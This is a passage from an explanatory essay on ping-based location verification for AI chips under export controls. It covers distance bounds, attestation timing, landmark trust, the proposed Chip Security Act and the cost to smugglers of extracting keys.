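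A landmark in Taipei is only about 170 km from mainland China, so a reply that takes 2 milliseconds doesn't rule out the mainland at either speed. To rule it out, the reply would have to arrive within 1.1 milliseconds. In a later design outline, IAPS recommends placing landmarks especially densely in Taiwan and South Korea for this reason.

### Showing which data centre a chip is in

A regulator might also want to confirm that a chip is in the data centre where its owner registered it. This requires either multilateration from several landmarks or one landmark very close to the building.

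Verifiable multilateration works badly over the internet. Cables bend and routers add delay, so the distance bounds for an honest chip are usually much too large to pass the protocol's tests. The operator can conclude only that the chip is somewhere in the area where the circles around the landmarks overlap.

Suppose three landmarks stand evenly around a data centre, each 200 km away and connected to it by straight fibre. Each reply takes 2 milliseconds, so at the vacuum speed of light the chip could be up to 300 km from each landmark. Circles of that radius around the landmarks overlap in an area that extends up to 145 km from the data centre. If the chip takes another millisecond to answer and the landmarks don't subtract it, the radius grows to 450 km and the area extends up to 315 km. A single landmark 10 km from the data centre would give the same 145 km limit as the first three if it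 received a reply within 0.9 milliseconds.

IAPS cites research with better results, including accuracy within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks. That method estimates distances from typical network delays, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how far a cheat with an unusually fast connection could shift the estimate.

### Adding the time to compute an answer

The next table adds computing time to the same 2-millisecond journey. The enclave and security-chip timings come from the trusted-hardware experiments described earlier. The GPU figure comes from *Confidential Compute Attestation Overview*, a guide on the website of the cloud company io.net.

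| Operation | Time | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 km | 300 km |
| Intel enclave answers an encrypted challenge | 185 microseconds | 219 km | 328 km |
| Older security chip signs a message | 0.5 seconds | 50,200 km | 75,300 km |
| Full attestation check of an Nvidia GPU | About 30 seconds | 3 million km | 4.5 million km |

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the last two bounds do not rule out any location. The GPU figure covers a whole verification procedure, including checks on the chip's certificates. A single signature should take much less time, and an operator would have to measure that time for each model of chip.

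The operator could then subtract the signing time, but only the shortest time the chip can achieve. IAPS suggests pinging each chip about 20 times and using the fastest reply. This works for network delay because every reply gives a valid upper bound on the distance, and the smallest bound is the most informative. It can fail if signing times vary. For example, if they range from 18 to 22 milliseconds and the landmark subtracts the average, 20, the fastest reply may come from an 18-millisecond signature, which makes the chip appear up to 300 km closer than it is.

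Signing before the timed phase and timing only a quick keyed answer avoids the problem, but the design of AI servers makes this harder. GPUs generally can't run the location protocol themselves, so in IAPS's design an ordinary processor in the same machine handles the connection and relays the GPU's signed messages. If that processor could answer the timed challenges alone, the landmark would measure the distance to the processor, and the GPU could be in another country. The secret used for the timed replies must therefore stay in the GPU.

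### Faster links and the choice of signal speed

Brass and Aarne warn that an owner could use *dark fibre*, spare cable that carries no other traffic, to return replies to a landmark sooner than expected. Whether this works depends on how the landmark converts time into distance.

IAPS's later outline uses pings between landmarks to measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. It sets a maximum distance for each delay, using a curve that lies above about 95% of the measurements. About one measurement in 20 therefore comes from servers that are farther apart than the curve allows, even though nobody is cheating. An owner with dark fibre can also exceed the maximum distance, because dark fibre avoids the congestion and detours that slowed the pings used to set the curve.

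A direct radio or laser link can beat a time limit based on the full speed of light in fibre, though dark fibre can't. If the limit for the Kuala Lumpur landmark were based on fibre speed, any reply within 18.7 milliseconds would be accepted as proof that the chip wasn't in China. But a chip with a straight radio path could meet that limit from about 2,800 km away, more than 900 km beyond the nearest point of Hainan. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum would be 12.5 milliseconds, and no link could carry a reply from China faster than that.

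The stricter limit can exclude honest chips, whose replies travel through ordinary fibre. Let ℓ be the length in kilometres of the cable route from the landmark to an honest chip, and let *p* be the total delay in milliseconds from computing and network equipment. The chip's reply takes ℓ/100 + *p* milliseconds, and the vacuum-speed limit for territory *L* kilometres away is *L*/150 milliseconds. The chip therefore passes if

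ℓ ≤ 2*L*/3 − 100*p*.

With no delay, the cable can be up to two-thirds as long as the distance to the restricted territory. Around Kuala Lumpur, that is about 1,250 km, or almost 750 km with a delay of 5 milliseconds. Johor Bahru, at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula, is about 290 km from Kuala Lumpur in a straight line, so one landmark could serve both cities without relying on fibre speed.

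Around Taipei, the maximum is 113 km with no delay and 13 km with a delay of 1 millisecond. A chip in Kaohsiung, about 300 km away, would need another landmark. The vacuum-speed limit is therefore practical in both places, but in Taiwan it requires nearby landmarks and chips that respond in well under a millisecond.

### Why delaying a reply does not help

A dishonest owner can always make a chip answer slowly. Under a fixed time limit, the only result is that the chip doesn't pass. Avellar and Grunewald correctly say that an owner could add delay to obscure a chip's location, but the delay can't help a chip in China pass.

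This protection depends on using the measured time only as an upper limit on distance. Some systems instead calculate the most likely position from all the delays. A chip's owner could then add delays that move the estimate from one country to another, much as a lone prover outside the landmarks' triangle can invent a position. An operator who wants to rule out a country shouldn't use such an estimate.

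Honest chips sometimes miss the limit too, so the operator can't treat one late reply as evidence of smuggling. Suppose congestion makes an honest chip fail 10% of its daily checks, and the failures are independent. If the chip needs only one pass a week, it will fail all seven checks about once in 10 million weeks. But a chip with a permanently slow connection would fail every time, and the operator would have to improve the connection or add a landmark. Each pass also shows only where the chip was at that moment, so with weekly checks a smuggler could have several days' head start.

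### Why the landmarks must be honest

All these limits assume that the landmark reports the time correctly. An attacker who controls the landmark can report a falsely short time. If a chip needs only one distance bound to pass, one compromised landmark is enough to make any chip pass.

Honest landmarks can't prove that another landmark's report is false, because a nearby chip may have a slow connection to them. Their measurements can still make the report suspicious. Suppose a landmark in Johor Bahru reports a round trip of 1 millisecond to a chip, while one in Kuala Lumpur measures 40 milliseconds to the same chip. If a round trip between the two landmarks takes 6 milliseconds, a round trip from Kuala Lumpur to the chip through Johor Bahru should take about 7. Internet routing could explain the difference, but an operator would have good reason to investigate.

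An operator could also require each chip to pass checks by two landmarks belonging to different companies. A cheater would then have to corrupt both landmarks, but a larger number of honest chips would fail because each would have to be close to two landmarks. IAPS suggests combining measurements with a method that tolerates a limited share of dishonest landmarks.

The operator must also know where each landmark is and whether its clock is accurate. If a landmark's clock runs 10% slow, it records 20 milliseconds as 18 and makes a chip appear 300 km closer. IAPS suggests running the landmarks' software in secure enclaves, which can attest to the software but not to the server's location. Landmarks can check one another by exchanging timed challenges, as long as most of them are honest.

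Designs also differ on who should run the network. Avellar and Grunewald assign it to chip manufacturers, and Nvidia uses its own servers. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends an independent operator certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. This seems safer, because a manufacturer would otherwise be checking its own customers using equipment that only it controls.

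### The Chip Security Act and chips that stay silent

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not yet passed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting when chips are diverted to "destinations of concern", and timed pings would be only one option.

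The Act aims to determine whether a chip has gone to a forbidden place, which a single landmark can establish. Other options include inspections and statements from companies, so the Act could take effect without any landmarks.

The Act would also let a smuggler evade location checks by keeping a chip from answering them. Landmarks can't reach chips that are in transit, in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet by their owner. IAPS's outline suggests that chips could slow down or stop working after repeated failures. But CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act doesn't require mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so under the Act alone, a chip that never answered would keep working.

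A chip's failure to respond would still give investigators a lead if someone is responsible for noticing it. The buyer is often a shell company that disappears after reselling the chips, so CSET recommends that one organisation keep track of where each chip should be, even when it changes hands. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing to install Nvidia's tracking software. That would cover an important group of customers but might miss smugglers who buy through resellers.

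### Does the theorem rule out chip location?

A sceptic can argue that the theorem makes chip location unsound against a state. A government that receives smuggled chips can study them in its own laboratories for years, and it has little reason to fear US penalties. Attackers with physical access have already extracted attestation keys from other commercial processors. If a state could do the same with AI chips, the landmarks could distinguish a real chip from a copy only by its position, and by the theorem no classical protocol can verify position alone. Quantum signals would at best locate a quantum receiver rather than the chip itself.

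One server in a permitted country could hold the keys of thousands of smuggled chips and answer location checks for all of them. Brass and Aarne expect location checks combined with a chip registry to make large-scale spoofing impractical for most attackers other than states. The Tech Policy Press article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that the proposed tracking rules don't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

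Supporters can answer that the theorem doesn't apply while the keys are secure, and that a check doesn't have to defeat every attacker. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive, and CSET expects checks to produce leads and impose costs on smugglers. Today a smuggler may only have to relabel the chips and ship them on. To keep the chips passing location checks, a smuggler would have to extract a separate key from each one and keep a device running at the declared address.

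Large shipments also give smugglers many chances to make a mistake. Grunewald says that some contain 10,000 GPUs. If an evasion method worked on 99.9% of chips and failures were independent, it would fail on ten chips in a shipment that size, on average, and the chance of no failures would be about 1 in 22,000. Even one chip that answered from the wrong country could justify an inspection. If the chips it failed on did not respond, though, they might look like chips that had not been smuggled but had connection problems.

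An inspection gives the regulator another way to catch a copied key, although inspectors can be deceived too. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors accused three men of using dummy servers with false serial-number stickers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requesting attestation from a sample of powered-on chips. A hidden link could relay that request to a chip abroad, so the inspector would do better to bring a portable landmark. If the GPU could respond as quickly as the Intel enclave, in 185 microseconds, the reply would show that the key was within 28 km. An inspector who also saw a working GPU produce the reply would have much better evidence than either check alone.

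The two sides can agree on the theorem and still disagree about how expensive or difficult it is to extract a key. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia, worth $300 million, or about $37,500 each. If extracting each key cost $1,000, it would add only about 3% to the price of a chip and deter few smugglers. If it took a specialist several weeks and often destroyed the chip, even a state would struggle to equip a large data centre this way.

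A design flaw that let attackers use software to extract the keys from every chip of one model would be worse, because the cost per chip could fall almost to zero. The supporters' argument is therefore reasonable when applied to ordinary smugglers and to chips with well-protected keys. The sceptic is right about a state that can extract keys cheaply, and adding landmarks wouldn't fix the problem.
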